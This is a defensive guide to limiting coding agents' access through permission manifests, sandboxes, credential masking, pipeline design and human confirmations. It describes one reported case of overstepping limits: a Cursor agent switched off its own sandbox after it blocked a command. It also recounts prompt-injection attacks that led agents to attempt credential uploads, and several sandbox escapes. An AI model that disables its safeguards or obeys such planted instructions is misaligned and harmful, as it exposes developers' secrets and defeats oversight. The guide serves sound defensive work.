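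Developers often give an agent its broadest access without deciding to. An agent on a laptop normally runs under the developer's account, which may have accumulated years of access from old projects, emergency repairs and deployments. An experienced engineer may remember which token controls the live database and avoid using it, but an agent that finds the same token while looking for a way past a login error can judge it only by what is in the file.

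## Write a least-privilege manifest and test that it is minimal

A least-privilege manifest lists the only files, commands, network addresses and credentials an agent may use for a particular kind of task, in a form that software can enforce.

### What a manifest has to state

Each entry names an operation, such as reading, writing, running a program or connecting to an address, and the resource it applies to. It also gives the scope, meaning how much of the resource the agent may use. A GitHub token's scope might be one repository, with the right to open pull requests but not merge them. Each entry also needs a duration and the name of whoever may change it. Teams often leave these out, so a permission that someone granted for an emergency repair can still be in force two years later.

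Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, use a small task that makes a good example. A developer asks the agent to rename a Python function from `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total` without changing what it does. Suppose the code is in a folder called `src`, and the developer has already changed the tests to call the new name, so the agent has no reason to edit them. The manifest could look like this:

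| Operation | Resource | Scope | Duration | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Project folder | Everything except .env files | This task | Project owner |
| Write | `src` folder | All files | This task | Developer |
| Write | Temporary folder | All files | This task | Developer |
| Run | Test program | One exact command | This task | Project owner |
| Connect | No addresses | None | This task | Project owner |
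| Use credentials | No credentials | None | This task | Project owner |

The table has rows for network access and credentials, even though the agent gets neither, so that a reviewer can see they were denied deliberately. The network ban applies only to the commands the agent runs, because the harness still has to contact the company that hosts the model. Write access to the temporary folder is a guess, because many test programs save files there but this one may not. Running the task without that access would show whether it is needed.

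### The same manifest in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, a beta feature of Codex that combines file and network rules under one name. A profile for the renaming task could be:

```toml
default_permissions = "rename"

[permissions.rename.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "write"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.rename.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
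"." = "read"
"src" = "write"
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.rename.network]
enabled = false
```

Here `:minimal` means the system files that common tools need. The profile covers the read, write and connect rows of the table, but it does not limit which commands may run. Adding an allow rule for the test command would weaken the protection, because the command would then run outside the sandbox. The profile also has no entry for credentials in environment variables, so the team has to clear those separately.

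Some settings can weaken the profile without an obvious sign. On Linux and Windows, Codex may search for the .env files only down to the stated depth, so a deeper one could stay readable. Codex also ignores the profile if any configuration file it loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, unless an administrator has set a list of allowed profiles.

Claude Code uses lists of rules, in the format of Anthropic's example settings file:

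```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Edit(/src/**)", "Bash(python -m pytest tests)"],
    "deny": ["Read(*.env)", "WebFetch", "mcp__*"],
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true
  }
}
```

This allow list only saves the developer from having to approve the actions on it. Tools missing from the list are still available to the model, as Anthropic notes in its documentation for developers who build on Claude Code. In Manual mode, the developer usually gets a prompt when the agent tries an unlisted action. The `dontAsk` mode comes closest to a true manifest, because Claude Code then refuses every unlisted action except its built-in read-only commands.

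The harness enforces these rules, so prompts and CLAUDE.md can't change them. But for shell commands, it compares the rule with the text of the command. Anthropic warns that a rule against `git push` misses the same action when the command has an extra option in the middle, and that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. The allowed test command also starts Python, so this version also needs a sandbox.

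Codex and Claude Code resolve conflicts between rules differently. In Codex, the more specific path takes precedence, so a profile can deny a documents folder and still allow one project inside it. In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides any allow rule, however specific, so the equivalent rules would block the project too. A team that uses both agents can share the table but has to write and test the rules for each agent separately.

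### What skills and MCP servers declare

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a manifest-like field, `allowed-tools`, which lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". The skill's author, whom the user may not know, fills in this field. It expands what the agent can do without asking, so it is more like a request for access than a limit. The specification's example pre-approves every git command, which is enough to let the agent run any program.

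The field is experimental, and support for it varies between agents. Another field, `compatibility`, lets the author describe a skill's requirements in free text, such as internet access, but it doesn't restrict anything. Willison (2025) called the specification "heavily under-specified", which is a fair criticism if it is to be used as a security control.

The labels on MCP tools are also only declarations by the server. OpenAI says Codex treats a tool labeled both destructive and read-only as destructive, which is sensible.

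Claude Code lets a team allow or deny MCP tools by server and tool name. However, it skips any MCP rule in a settings file if the rule restricts a tool's inputs. A team can therefore allow a tool that opens pull requests, but can't use these rules to limit it to one repository. The team can reliably set that limit on the account the server logs in with.

In *Sema Code*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a coding-agent framework with separate permission rules for file edits, shell commands, skills and MCP tools. They argue that these carry different risks. For example, an edit can be undone within a session, but a shell command may not be reversible. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while other approvals can last for the whole project. The framework checks shell commands by their first word, so approving `python` causes the same problem as in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues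 did not test the permission rules in isolation, so the rules' effect on security is unknown.

| Format | What it covers | Duration | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex permission profile | Files and network addresses for local commands | While the profile is active | Operating system and a network proxy |
| Claude Code rules | Tools, command text, file paths, web domains, MCP tools | Until someone removes the rule | Harness |
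| Sema Code permissions | File edits, shell commands, skills, MCP tools | Session for edits, project for the rest | Harness |
| `allowed-tools` in a skill | Tools to run without approval | Not stated | Depends on the agent |
| `compatibility` in a skill | Requirements in free text | Not stated | Nothing |
| MCP tool labels | Whether a tool is destructive or read-only | Not stated | Nothing, unless the harness acts on the label |

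Codex profiles, the strongest format in the table, do not govern MCP servers, app connectors or browser tools, which have their own controls. A team with a strict profile and a connected database server therefore needs a second manifest, which may consist only of the database account's permissions.

### Who may change the manifest, and when it ends

If the agent can edit its own manifest, a planted instruction can make it do so. Codex's built-in workspace profile keeps Codex's settings folder read-only, and OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile so that this protection carries over. The renaming profile also protects the folder, because it makes everything in the project read-only except `src`.

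A project can also supply its own settings. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex loads these only after the user has trusted the project. Claude Code also waits for that trust before applying a project's allow rules, but it applies the project's deny rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

Organisations can take the decision away from individual developers. In Codex, an administrator can list the permitted profiles, and Codex then refuses all others, including any that a future version adds. In Claude Code, an administrator can make the organisation's managed settings the only source of permission rules. Without managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, developers should be careful with add-ons called mods, because a mod can then approve an action that a deny rule would refuse.

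Codex profiles and Claude Code rules have no setting for an end date. In Claude Code, approvals to edit files end with the session, but saved rules for shell commands stay in force. A team can instead pass rules on the command line for a single run without saving them. In Codex, a developer can switch back to the read-only profile after the task. Both methods depend on someone doing this every time, so a script that starts the agent with the right manifest is more reliable than a written procedure.

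### How research systems turn a request into permissions

Writing a manifest for every task takes time, and researchers have tried to automate parts of the work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 papers and systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. It covers how the user specifies a policy, how the system derives its internal rules from it, and how the system enforces those rules. The table gives the number of systems that used each approach. Some used more than one.

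| Stage | Approaches |
|---|---|
| The user specifies | Free text (6), fixed options such as "always" or "never" (5), security labels (3), structured rules (2), program code (1), nothing (5) |
| The system derives its rules | Uses the user's policy unchanged (9), has a model predict the rules from the request or context (7), has a model translate the user's policy (4), translates it with ordinary software (2), no derivation (1) |
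| The system enforces them | Ordinary software (12, including 3 that also ask the user), code written by a model (4), a model's judgement (3), the tool's provider (1), nothing (1) |

For the renaming task, a system that predicts permissions might give the agent write access to `src` and nothing else, without the developer having to write a rule. But if the model predicts permissions after reading the README, an instruction planted there can influence the permissions as well as the agent's actions. It is safer to derive the manifest from the developer's request alone, before the agent reads anything, and have a person check it.

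Michael and Roesner identify three main aims in this research: little work for the user, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. They conclude that none of the 21 systems fully achieves all three. That may be slightly too strong, since their own lists put one system, FORGE, under all three. They found that no system had a mathematical proof that its enforcement code was correct. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

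Commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions but worse in other ways. Michael and Roesner tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, and found that most either asked the user constantly or had a model decide with little explanation. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even when it was set to require approval, which they reproduced at least three times. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, an old session kept its permission to delete files if the user reopened it. These products change quickly and may behave differently now. But a permission's label is not enough to show what it does or when it ends, so a team should test each setting before relying on it.

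### Remove one permission and run the task again

A manifest can be enforceable and still too broad. Shi and colleagues' tool, Aletheia, tests whether a task needs a permission by removing it. They designed the tool to find malicious context files, which they call rule files.

In their example, the developer asks for the function to be renamed, but someone has added an instruction to the rule file to upload an archive to another machine first. A language model translates this instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, to run a file-transfer program and to connect to the other machine. Software checks the translation for valid syntax and types, and Aletheia also checks that the permissions match the instruction. It then does four runs:

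1. Run the task in a sandbox with all three permissions, and test the resulting code.
2. Restore the original project, remove only the permission to read the archive, and run and test again.
3. Restore the project and the first permission, remove only the permission to run the transfer program, and repeat.
4. Restore everything again, remove only the permission to connect, and repeat.

The same tests apply to all four runs. They check that the new function name works, the old name is gone, and the function gives the right results for an empty basket, an ordinary one and a discounted one. The rule file stays unchanged throughout, so the agent still receives the instruction to upload the archive. If the sandbox blocks part of the upload and the agent still renames the function correctly, the task did not need the blocked permission.

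Let C be the full set of permissions, C₋ₚ that set without permission p, and A(C) the set of actions that C allows. Aletheia reports p as unnecessary if the tests pass under both C and C₋ₚ and A(C₋ₚ) is strictly smaller than A(C). It flags the rule file if at least one permission is unnecessary.

Comparing the allowed actions matters because permissions can overlap. Suppose the rule file also lists permission to read the whole project folder, which contains the archive. Removing only the archive permission would not change what the agent can do, so a successful run would not show whether the agent needed access to the archive.

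The full run is risky because it lets the agent carry out the upload. Anyone copying the method should use an isolated machine, a dummy destination and no real secrets.

### What the results show

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 attack rules from AIShellJack, a set of prompt injections for coding agents, and on 85 benign rules, 80 of which were real files from GitHub. Aletheia flagged all 314 attacks and three of the benign rules, a false-positive rate of 3.5 per cent. Testing a benign rule took 44.35 seconds and cost about $0.22 on average, but the study does not give these figures for the attacks. Rules that call for more permissions take longer to test, because n permissions require n + 1 runs.

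The perfect detection rate is impressive but less surprising given that every test used the same renaming task with GPT-5.5, and renaming a function needs very little access. An attack that calls for three extra permissions escapes detection only if the full run fails or all three restricted runs fail.

The low false-positive rate is harder to explain. Ordinary rule files often tell the agent to run a code formatter or install something, and renaming a function requires neither, so one might expect more than three of the 85 benign files to raise an alarm. Perhaps most of them called only for access that the sandbox already gave every run, or for tools that the test environment lacked. Aletheia cannot make a valid comparison when a tool is missing. The paper does not report how many benign files fall into each group, so the rate may be higher in a project where all the tools are installed.

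The attacks also came from an existing collection, so they were not tailored to Aletheia. Aletheia looks for unnecessary permissions, so it would miss an instruction that needs no new access, such as one to weaken the code the agent is already editing. It would also miss a rule that made the agent fail the task, since the method requires the full run to pass. A team should send failed runs to a person for review instead of counting them as clean.

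### Most alarms would still be false

Like the injection detectors, Aletheia would raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one rule file in 1,000 is malicious, a false-positive rate of 3.5 per cent would produce about 35 false alarms (999 × 0.035) for each malicious file. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from three errors in only 85 benign files. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 10 per cent, which would mean between about 7 and 100 false alarms.

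This rate is more manageable than it would be for a detector that scans every tool result, because a team only needs to test a rule file when it is new or has changed. Each alarm identifies a permission and the instruction that called for it. If a reviewer needs three minutes per alarm, the 36 alarms from 1,000 files take less than two hours to review. The tests would cost about $220 and take roughly 12 hours if run one after another.

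Shi and colleagues suggest testing rule files against tasks that cover their intended use. A permission to publish packages looks suspicious when the task is to rename a function, but not when it is to release a new version. A team could therefore choose five typical tasks and flag a permission only if none of them needs it. At the same price and speed per test, this would cost about $1.10 and take just under four minutes per file. But a malicious instruction could go undetected if it uses a permission that one of the five tasks needs.

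### Test a manifest the team wrote itself

The same method works for a manifest. For the renaming task, the team would first run the task under the full manifest. They would then remove write access to the temporary folder, confirm that the agent can no longer write there, and run the task again from a clean copy. If the tests pass, the team can delete that entry from the manifest.

A failed run doesn't prove that the agent needs the permission, because agents also fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose one run in ten fails that way, and the manifest contains five unnecessary entries. If the team tests each entry with one run, the chance of wrongly keeping at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the team repeats each failed run twice and keeps the entry only if all three runs fail, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

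Removing permissions one at a time can also make a necessary permission look unnecessary. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two editing tools can both rename the function, so the task succeeds when either one is removed but fails when both are. The team should therefore remove all the apparently unnecessary entries together and run the task again before adopting the shorter manifest.

Weak tests are the greatest risk because they can make a needed permission look unnecessary. Suppose a program generates the project's documentation from its code, and the context file tells the agent to run it after every change. The tests check only the renamed function, so they pass even when the agent lacks permission to run the documentation program. The team removes the permission, and the published documentation keeps the old function name. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because the tests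 never check the documentation.

The tests should come from the developer's request, not from the rule file under inspection. Otherwise, an attacker could write a rule that makes the upload part of the task, and a test based on that rule would count the upload as necessary.

### Can permissions express what the developer meant?

A needed permission can still be misused. Suppose the task is to publish a new version of a package, and the manifest grants only the package registry token and a connection to the registry. The task fails if either is missing, so the manifest is minimal. The agent could still use the same access to publish a private file along with the package. OpenAI similarly notes that network rules control where traffic can go but don't ensure that an allowed destination is trustworthy.

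Some people would respond by writing finer rules. The registry token could cover one package, and the publishing tool could accept only files on a fixed list. A manifest that changes with each task would match the developer's intent even more closely. Such rules would have blocked many of the incidents described earlier. The agent that deleted branches on a shared server needed permission only for the developer's own machine, and the PocketOS agent didn't need the hosting token. These rules are also consistent, while a model that guesses at the developer's intentions may not be.

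The same operation on the same file can be right or wrong depending on the reason for it. Deleting a test is correct if the feature it checked no longer exists, but wrong if the test has found a real fault. The developer may not have thought about the case in advance, and may change their mind after seeing the first result. A rule detailed enough to cover every case would take longer to write than many of the tasks take to complete.

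Michael and Roesner distinguish user permissions from alignment with the user's intent. Permissions can enforce that intent, a security policy or some other aim, and sometimes they must block what the user wants. For example, a customer service agent must not give one customer access to another's account, even if the first customer clearly asks for it.

That distinction seems right for coding agents too. A manifest can express much of what the developer meant, especially which things the task should never touch. It is much less useful for judging what the agent does with the things it has to touch. Write access to `src` lets the agent rename the function but also change how the discount is calculated. The tests may catch that if they cover the discount. Otherwise, someone has to read the change.

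## Enforce the limits outside the model, on laptops and in build pipelines

A line in CLAUDE.md such as "never read the .env file" is only an instruction to the model, and it can't block a call to read the file if the model outputs one anyway. A limit holds regardless of the model's output only if other software enforces it and the agent can't change that software.

Cursor's agent has broken that last condition. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a Forever Security test in which a web page led the agent to attempt an attacker's command. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't always work, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October. Debian's *CVE-2026-50548* records a related flaw in versions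 before 3.0. The sandbox allowed writes to whichever folder a command ran in, and the agent could choose that folder.

### How a sandbox restricts a command

A harness can inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA points out that it loses control once the command starts another program. The operating system can restrict that second program too. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or bubblewrap, a Linux tool, and works like this:

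1. The harness starts the command with a list of folders it may read and write. Every program the command starts has the same limits.
2. If one of these programs tries to open a file outside the list, the operating system refuses and returns an error.
3. The command has no direct route to the internet. It sends its requests to a proxy, a relay program that the harness runs outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy compares the requested host name with an allowlist. It forwards the request if the name is on the list, and otherwise refuses it or waits for a decision.

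The proxy also refuses host names that resolve only to local addresses, including the address of the cloud metadata service. By default, it doesn't decrypt traffic, so it allows or blocks a connection based only on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out, and that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise where it is really connecting.

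The proxy can also have bugs. According to Хакер's *Anthropic исправила проблему обхода песочницы в Claude Code* (2026), the researcher Aonan Guan found an allowlist bypass in Claude Code that had existed for about five and a half months. Anthropic says it had found and fixed the bug before he reported it, but it published no advisory. Guan says an earlier flaw made a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allow it all. He argues that a broken sandbox is in one respect worse than none, because its users believe they are protected. A team should therefore test its sandbox after each update by having the agent try to reach a forbidden address.

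A sandboxed program may also act through a program outside the sandbox. Claude Code's macOS sandbox blocks Apple Events, which let one application control another. On Linux, an optional filter blocks Unix sockets, the channels that programs on the same machine use to communicate. Limits on memory, running time and the number of processes help against runaway commands but do little to prevent theft.

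Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw can give code in the sandbox control of the whole machine. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, and says the extra delay is often modest compared with the time the model takes. It also recommends rebuilding long-lived sandboxes regularly, perhaps weekly, because secrets and code from old projects build up in them.

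### Keep credentials on the other side of the boundary

An agent often needs to use a token without needing to know it. Claude Code can mask a credential in three steps:

1. The harness gives the command a placeholder instead of the real token.
2. The command includes the placeholder in its request.
3. The proxy checks the destination and, if the developer has allowed the token to go there, swaps in the real value.

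If the token is masked, a planted instruction to upload it would leak only a placeholder. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature that Anthropic still calls experimental. The developer should also name the permitted hosts for each token; otherwise, the proxy supplies the real value to every domain on the allowlist. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but not credential files, which it blocks completely.

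Code in the sandbox can still misuse a credential that it can't copy. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* gives an example from Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in a small virtual machine. The developer's SSH key, used to log in to other servers, stays outside the virtual machine, but code inside can request logins with it while the session lasts. The damage depends on what the credential permits and for how long. NVIDIA suggests using a broker, a separate service that issues short-lived tokens for the current task.

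The program that holds the credentials also becomes a target. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a flaw in the Docker Sandboxes proxy, which Docker patched on 30 November 2026. If a third-party agent kit changed after the developer approved it, the proxy could send credentials to destinations the developer never approved. The attack did not require the agent to escape from its virtual machine. The flaw affected 13 service integrations, including GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic. The findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

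### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

The table compares the two agents on a developer's own machine, using Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June. Some of Codex's defaults may have changed since.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Writes | Working folder, added folders and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders |
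| Network | Allowlist starts empty; a new domain needs approval | Off |
| Project files the sandbox protects | Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks, Git hooks and configuration, editor settings | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Separate Windows sandbox |

Except in the first and last rows, the Claude Code column describes the sandbox once it is turned on. By default, neither tool stops the agent from reading secrets. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, found that Codex's workspace sandbox, like Claude Code's, does not restrict reads. A team has to add read restrictions itself.

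Both agents have a setting that can catch people out. In Codex, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access unless the developer also turns on the network proxy. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing. The following user settings prevent that and stop the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox:

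```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"] },
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"] }
  }
}
```

The two denied folders usually hold SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials. These settings apply only to shell commands. Permission rules control Claude Code's own file and web tools, so those rules need matching entries. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its separate sandbox program to cover those tools, local MCP servers and hooks.

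A container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs inside a development container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials. For its own staff, OpenAI requires the Codex sandbox, allows expected network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It configures Codex to send eligible approval requests to a reviewing agent instead of a person.

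### One injected request under four sandboxes

In the example of the unfamiliar library, the README tells the agent to send a credentials file to an external address. The file is in the developer's home folder, outside the project. In this scenario, the model obeys by running a shell command, and no approval prompt appears. "File isolation" here blocks both reads and writes outside the project, which is stricter than either product's default.

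| Sandbox | Can the command read the file? | Can it reach the address? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | The credentials leak |
| File isolation alone | No | Yes | The credentials are safe, but anything in the project can leak |
| Network isolation alone | Yes | No | Nothing leaks immediately, but the agent can prepare a later leak |
| Both | No | No | The request fails |

With file isolation alone, the attacker could ask for the project's source code instead, or for an .env file left in the folder. With network isolation alone, the agent could copy the credentials into a test log that the developer later publishes. It could also change a startup file that runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer opens a terminal. Anthropic also says both kinds of isolation are required, because an agent that escapes one can often use that freedom to get around the other.

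Claude Code's default sandbox falls between the last two rows of the table. It blocks changes to the startup file but lets the command read the credentials. The agent could still copy them into a project file, or the developer could approve the unknown address when prompted.

### What a working sandbox still permits

Neither kind of isolation stops the agent from writing bad code. Suppose a bug report about a login page contains a planted instruction to accept expired sessions, and the agent is allowed to edit the login code. The agent can make the change without secrets or internet access, and the tests pass because none of them covers expiry. Once the team releases it, the code runs on the company's servers with access to customers' accounts. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance explicitly excludes manipulated output from its scope and leaves it to users. Tighter isolation would not catch the problem,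 but better tests and a careful review of the change could.

The npm registry in the settings above accepts uploads as well as downloads, so an agent with a publishing token, as in the package-publishing task, could upload a private file. If the task only needs downloads, the sandbox shouldn't have the token, and an internal mirror that refuses uploads would be safer still.

### When a program outside reads the agent's files

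Restricting an agent to a project folder does not fully contain it, because other programs use the files there. An editor searches the folder for a Python interpreter, its Git integration scans the project's history, and a task runner loads saved tasks. Some of the files these programs read specify other programs to run. An agent can therefore write a file in the folder, and another program may later act on it with the developer's full access.

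*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven findings in July, most of which worked roughly this way. They affected Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. One involved Docker Desktop, which runs outside the sandbox with broad access to the computer and could act on the agent's behalf.

| Finding | Product | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Project hooks ran outside the sandbox | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
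| The editor ran a Python interpreter the agent had changed | Cursor | Fixed |
| Git data in an unexpected folder escaped the file rules | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| A Git command on the safe list could run other code | Codex | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a high-severity bounty |
| Docker gave access to files outside the workspace | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Cursor fixed it; the other two did not treat it as a vulnerability |
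| A sandbox allowed everything it didn't specifically block | Antigravity | Google downgraded it as hard to exploit |
| The editor later ran a task the agent had written | Antigravity | Google downgraded it as hard to exploit |

Public vulnerability records support two of the Cursor rows. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) confirms that Cursor could run a project's hooks without separate approval, and NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* covers the Docker escape on macOS. Cohen and colleagues list the Docker finding as fixed, but Lisichkin's own account shows that it was fixed only in Cursor. OpenAI agreed the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed the finding as informational. It said its current permissions block access to Docker's socket unless someone explicitly allows it. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk.

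OpenAI's position is reasonable as a statement about the defaults, since Lisichkin had turned network access on. Google's position is harder to accept. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google patched neither Antigravity finding, partly because an attack requires the developer to trust a poisoned project. Developers open other people's projects as a normal part of their job. Pillar Security, where the three researchers work, benefits from the attention because it sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff. Still, the fixes from Cursor and OpenAI suggest that the main problem is real.

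Forever Security found the same weakness in the built-in browsers of Codex and VS Code, where an opened project file could read the rest of the disk. Help Net Security reported that neither product had a fix by 29 October. Microsoft declined Forever Security's report because the developer has to trust the project folder first.

Blocking writes to known configuration files helps, and Claude Code and Codex both enforce this outside the model. But no list can cover every file that might run later. For example, an agent that fixes build problems has to edit build scripts, which the developer will then run.

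It is safer to give the agent its own copy of the project. Docker Sandboxes shares the live folder by default, so Git hooks and build scripts written inside the sandbox can still affect the developer's machine. @IT notes that a poisoned hook would not appear in the list of changes that Git shows a reviewer. With the `--clone` option, the agent works on a copy instead. The developer can then run the tests inside the sandbox, bring back only the reviewed changes to tracked files, and delete the copy. This takes longer than editing in place, and the developer can no longer watch each change appear in the editor.

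### Why build pipelines are more exposed

A build pipeline is a set of jobs that a server runs automatically, for example when someone opens an issue or proposes a change. Teams now put agents in these jobs to sort issues, review code and suggest fixes. On a public project, a stranger can trigger the agent and write its input. The server often holds tokens for publishing releases or managing cloud machines. Nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so the harness has to either allow an action in advance or refuse it.

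Guan demonstrated the problem in an attack he called Comment and Control. Хакер reports that attackers could use comments, issue descriptions and pull requests to take over three agents running in GitHub's pipelines: Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. Combined with the flaw in Claude Code's network allowlist, this could have exposed GitHub tokens and cloud credentials. Fixing the allowlist blocks one way to send secrets out, but the pipeline still gives strangers' text to an agent that can access those secrets. In August 2026, Pillar Security described how an issue on the Gemini CLI project had led to the compromise of a Google Cloud project.

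An incident at Cline, the maker of an open-source coding agent, shows how a job without publishing rights can still affect a release. In December 2025, Cline began using Claude to sort new issues and let it run shell commands. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could take over this job by planting an instruction in an issue title. The job held no release tokens, but it shared a cache of saved files with the nightly release job, which did. An attacker who tampered with the cache could expose those tokens.

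Cline removed the issue-sorting job after the disclosure, but it revoked the wrong npm token. About a week later, someone used the token that was still valid to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines and stayed available for about eight hours. Cline then revoked the right token and moved to short-lived publishing credentials. Those make a stolen token less useful, but preventing the issue-sorting job from influencing the release would have required separate caches.

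In July 2025, an attacker put instructions for an agent into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code. In its security bulletin, Amazon blamed a GitHub token in the build configuration that had more access than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the project, and the pipeline included that code in the next release. The code was meant to make an agent delete files and cloud resources, but according to Amazon, a syntax error stopped it from running. Amazon revoked the credentials, removed the code and issued a new version. The pipeline was vulnerable, even though the agent wasn't running in it, because a build token could change the source code and there was no independent check before the release.

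### Let the agent propose and a separate job publish

The safest general design keeps the agent's job from changing anything that matters. It reads the input and returns a proposal in a fixed format. A second job, which contains no model, checks the proposal and publishes it with a narrow token. Here is an outline for labelling issues on GitHub:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

permissions: {}

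jobs:
  propose:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
    # Run the agent and save one proposed label.

  publish:
    needs: propose
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    # Check the label against a fixed list, then apply it.
```

The empty `permissions` line removes the default access, and each job gets back only what it needs. The publishing job takes the issue number from GitHub, not from the agent's answer, so a planted instruction can't redirect the label to another issue. The worst the agent can do through this route is choose the wrong label from the list. If the agent could reply in free text, an attacker could get it to post a misleading message or a link under the project's name.

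The harness can narrow the agent's job further by offering the model only the tools the task needs, which is called capability scoping. For labelling, one tool could return the text of the current issue and another could submit a label. The model would have no shell, so a planted instruction could not get it to run commands. Codex has a broader option for pipelines, a read-only mode in which it never asks for approval.

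The key for the service that runs the model is hard to remove because the harness needs it, and a shell command may be able to read it from the environment. Claude Code's `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting strips credentials from the environment of the programs it starts. A proxy outside the job could hold the key instead. Either way, the key should have a spending limit and belong only to this job, so that the only harm from a leak is a limited amount of spending.

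Code changes need more steps, because testing a proposed change means running code that a stranger may have influenced:

1. A setup job downloads the dependencies. It may use the network, but the agent hasn't started yet.
2. The agent works on a copy without release secrets or general internet access, and saves its changes as a patch, a file that lists the edited lines.
3. A checking job rejects patches that are too large or that touch pipeline files, context files, hooks or other protected paths.
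4. A test job applies the patch and runs the tests in a fresh sandbox with no secrets.
5. A publishing job opens a pull request. It never runs the proposed code, and its token can't merge the request or publish a release.

None of these jobs should share a writable cache with the release job. Codex's cloud service already separates the first two steps. According to OpenAI, secrets are available only during setup, and the agent then works offline by default.

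This design is slower and takes more maintenance than giving one agent a token and a shell. An agent that needs a new dependency halfway through a task also has to stop and wait for another setup run. A small team could start by withholding the release token from agents that sort issues or review code, since they don't need it. The pull request may still contain harmful code, so the decision to merge should be made by someone who has read the change.

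## Decide what a person must confirm

Merging a change is one of several decisions a team can reserve for a person. Another is a trust confirmation, in which the person explicitly agrees to trust a folder, start a helper program or permit an action. An agent may ask for all three in similar dialog boxes, and the developer may answer each with the same key, but they grant very different amounts of access.

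### What each confirmation authorises

The table shows how Claude Code treated each kind of confirmation in autumn 2026.

| Confirmation | What it authorises | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a folder | The project's own settings, including its allow rules and any extra folders it lists | Saved for later sessions, except in the home directory |
| Approving one action | That action | Once |
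| Saving an approval for a shell command | Every command that matches the rule | Until someone removes the rule |
| Saving an approval for file edits | Further edits without a prompt | Until the session ends |
| Approving a plan | A switch to a mode in which the agent can start editing | Until the session ends or the developer changes the mode |

Folder trust is the broadest of these. According to Anthropic, trust given anywhere in a Git repository covers the whole repository, except for repositories nested inside it. Outside a repository, trust extends to subfolders, though some content in them still needs separate confirmation.

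In a permission prompt, the option to approve an action once can be one line away from the option to save that approval for future use. In Anthropic's example, the agent asks to run `npm test`. The first option runs it once, and the second also saves a rule for `npm test *`, which covers the same command with any arguments. If the agent joins several commands, one keypress can save up to five rules. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, so developers who read the prompt can see what they would be approving.

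An agent's reason for requesting a reusable permission may not be trustworthy. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that content in a repository can influence which reusable permissions an agent requests. A developer should therefore compare the permission with the task, and approve only the current action if the permission covers more than the task needs.

In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the developer approves it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes two ways to approve the plan. The first switches the session to auto mode, and the second has the developer approve each edit. If the developer started the session with permission checks bypassed, the first option instead turns off nearly all further prompts.

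The plan is only text in the context, not a permission rule. Suppose a developer approves a plan to edit three files and run the tests, and the agent later tries to delete a folder of old scripts too. The mode the developer chose determines whether it can. Developers can edit a plan before they approve it, but they need a deny rule or a sandbox to block an action that must never happen.

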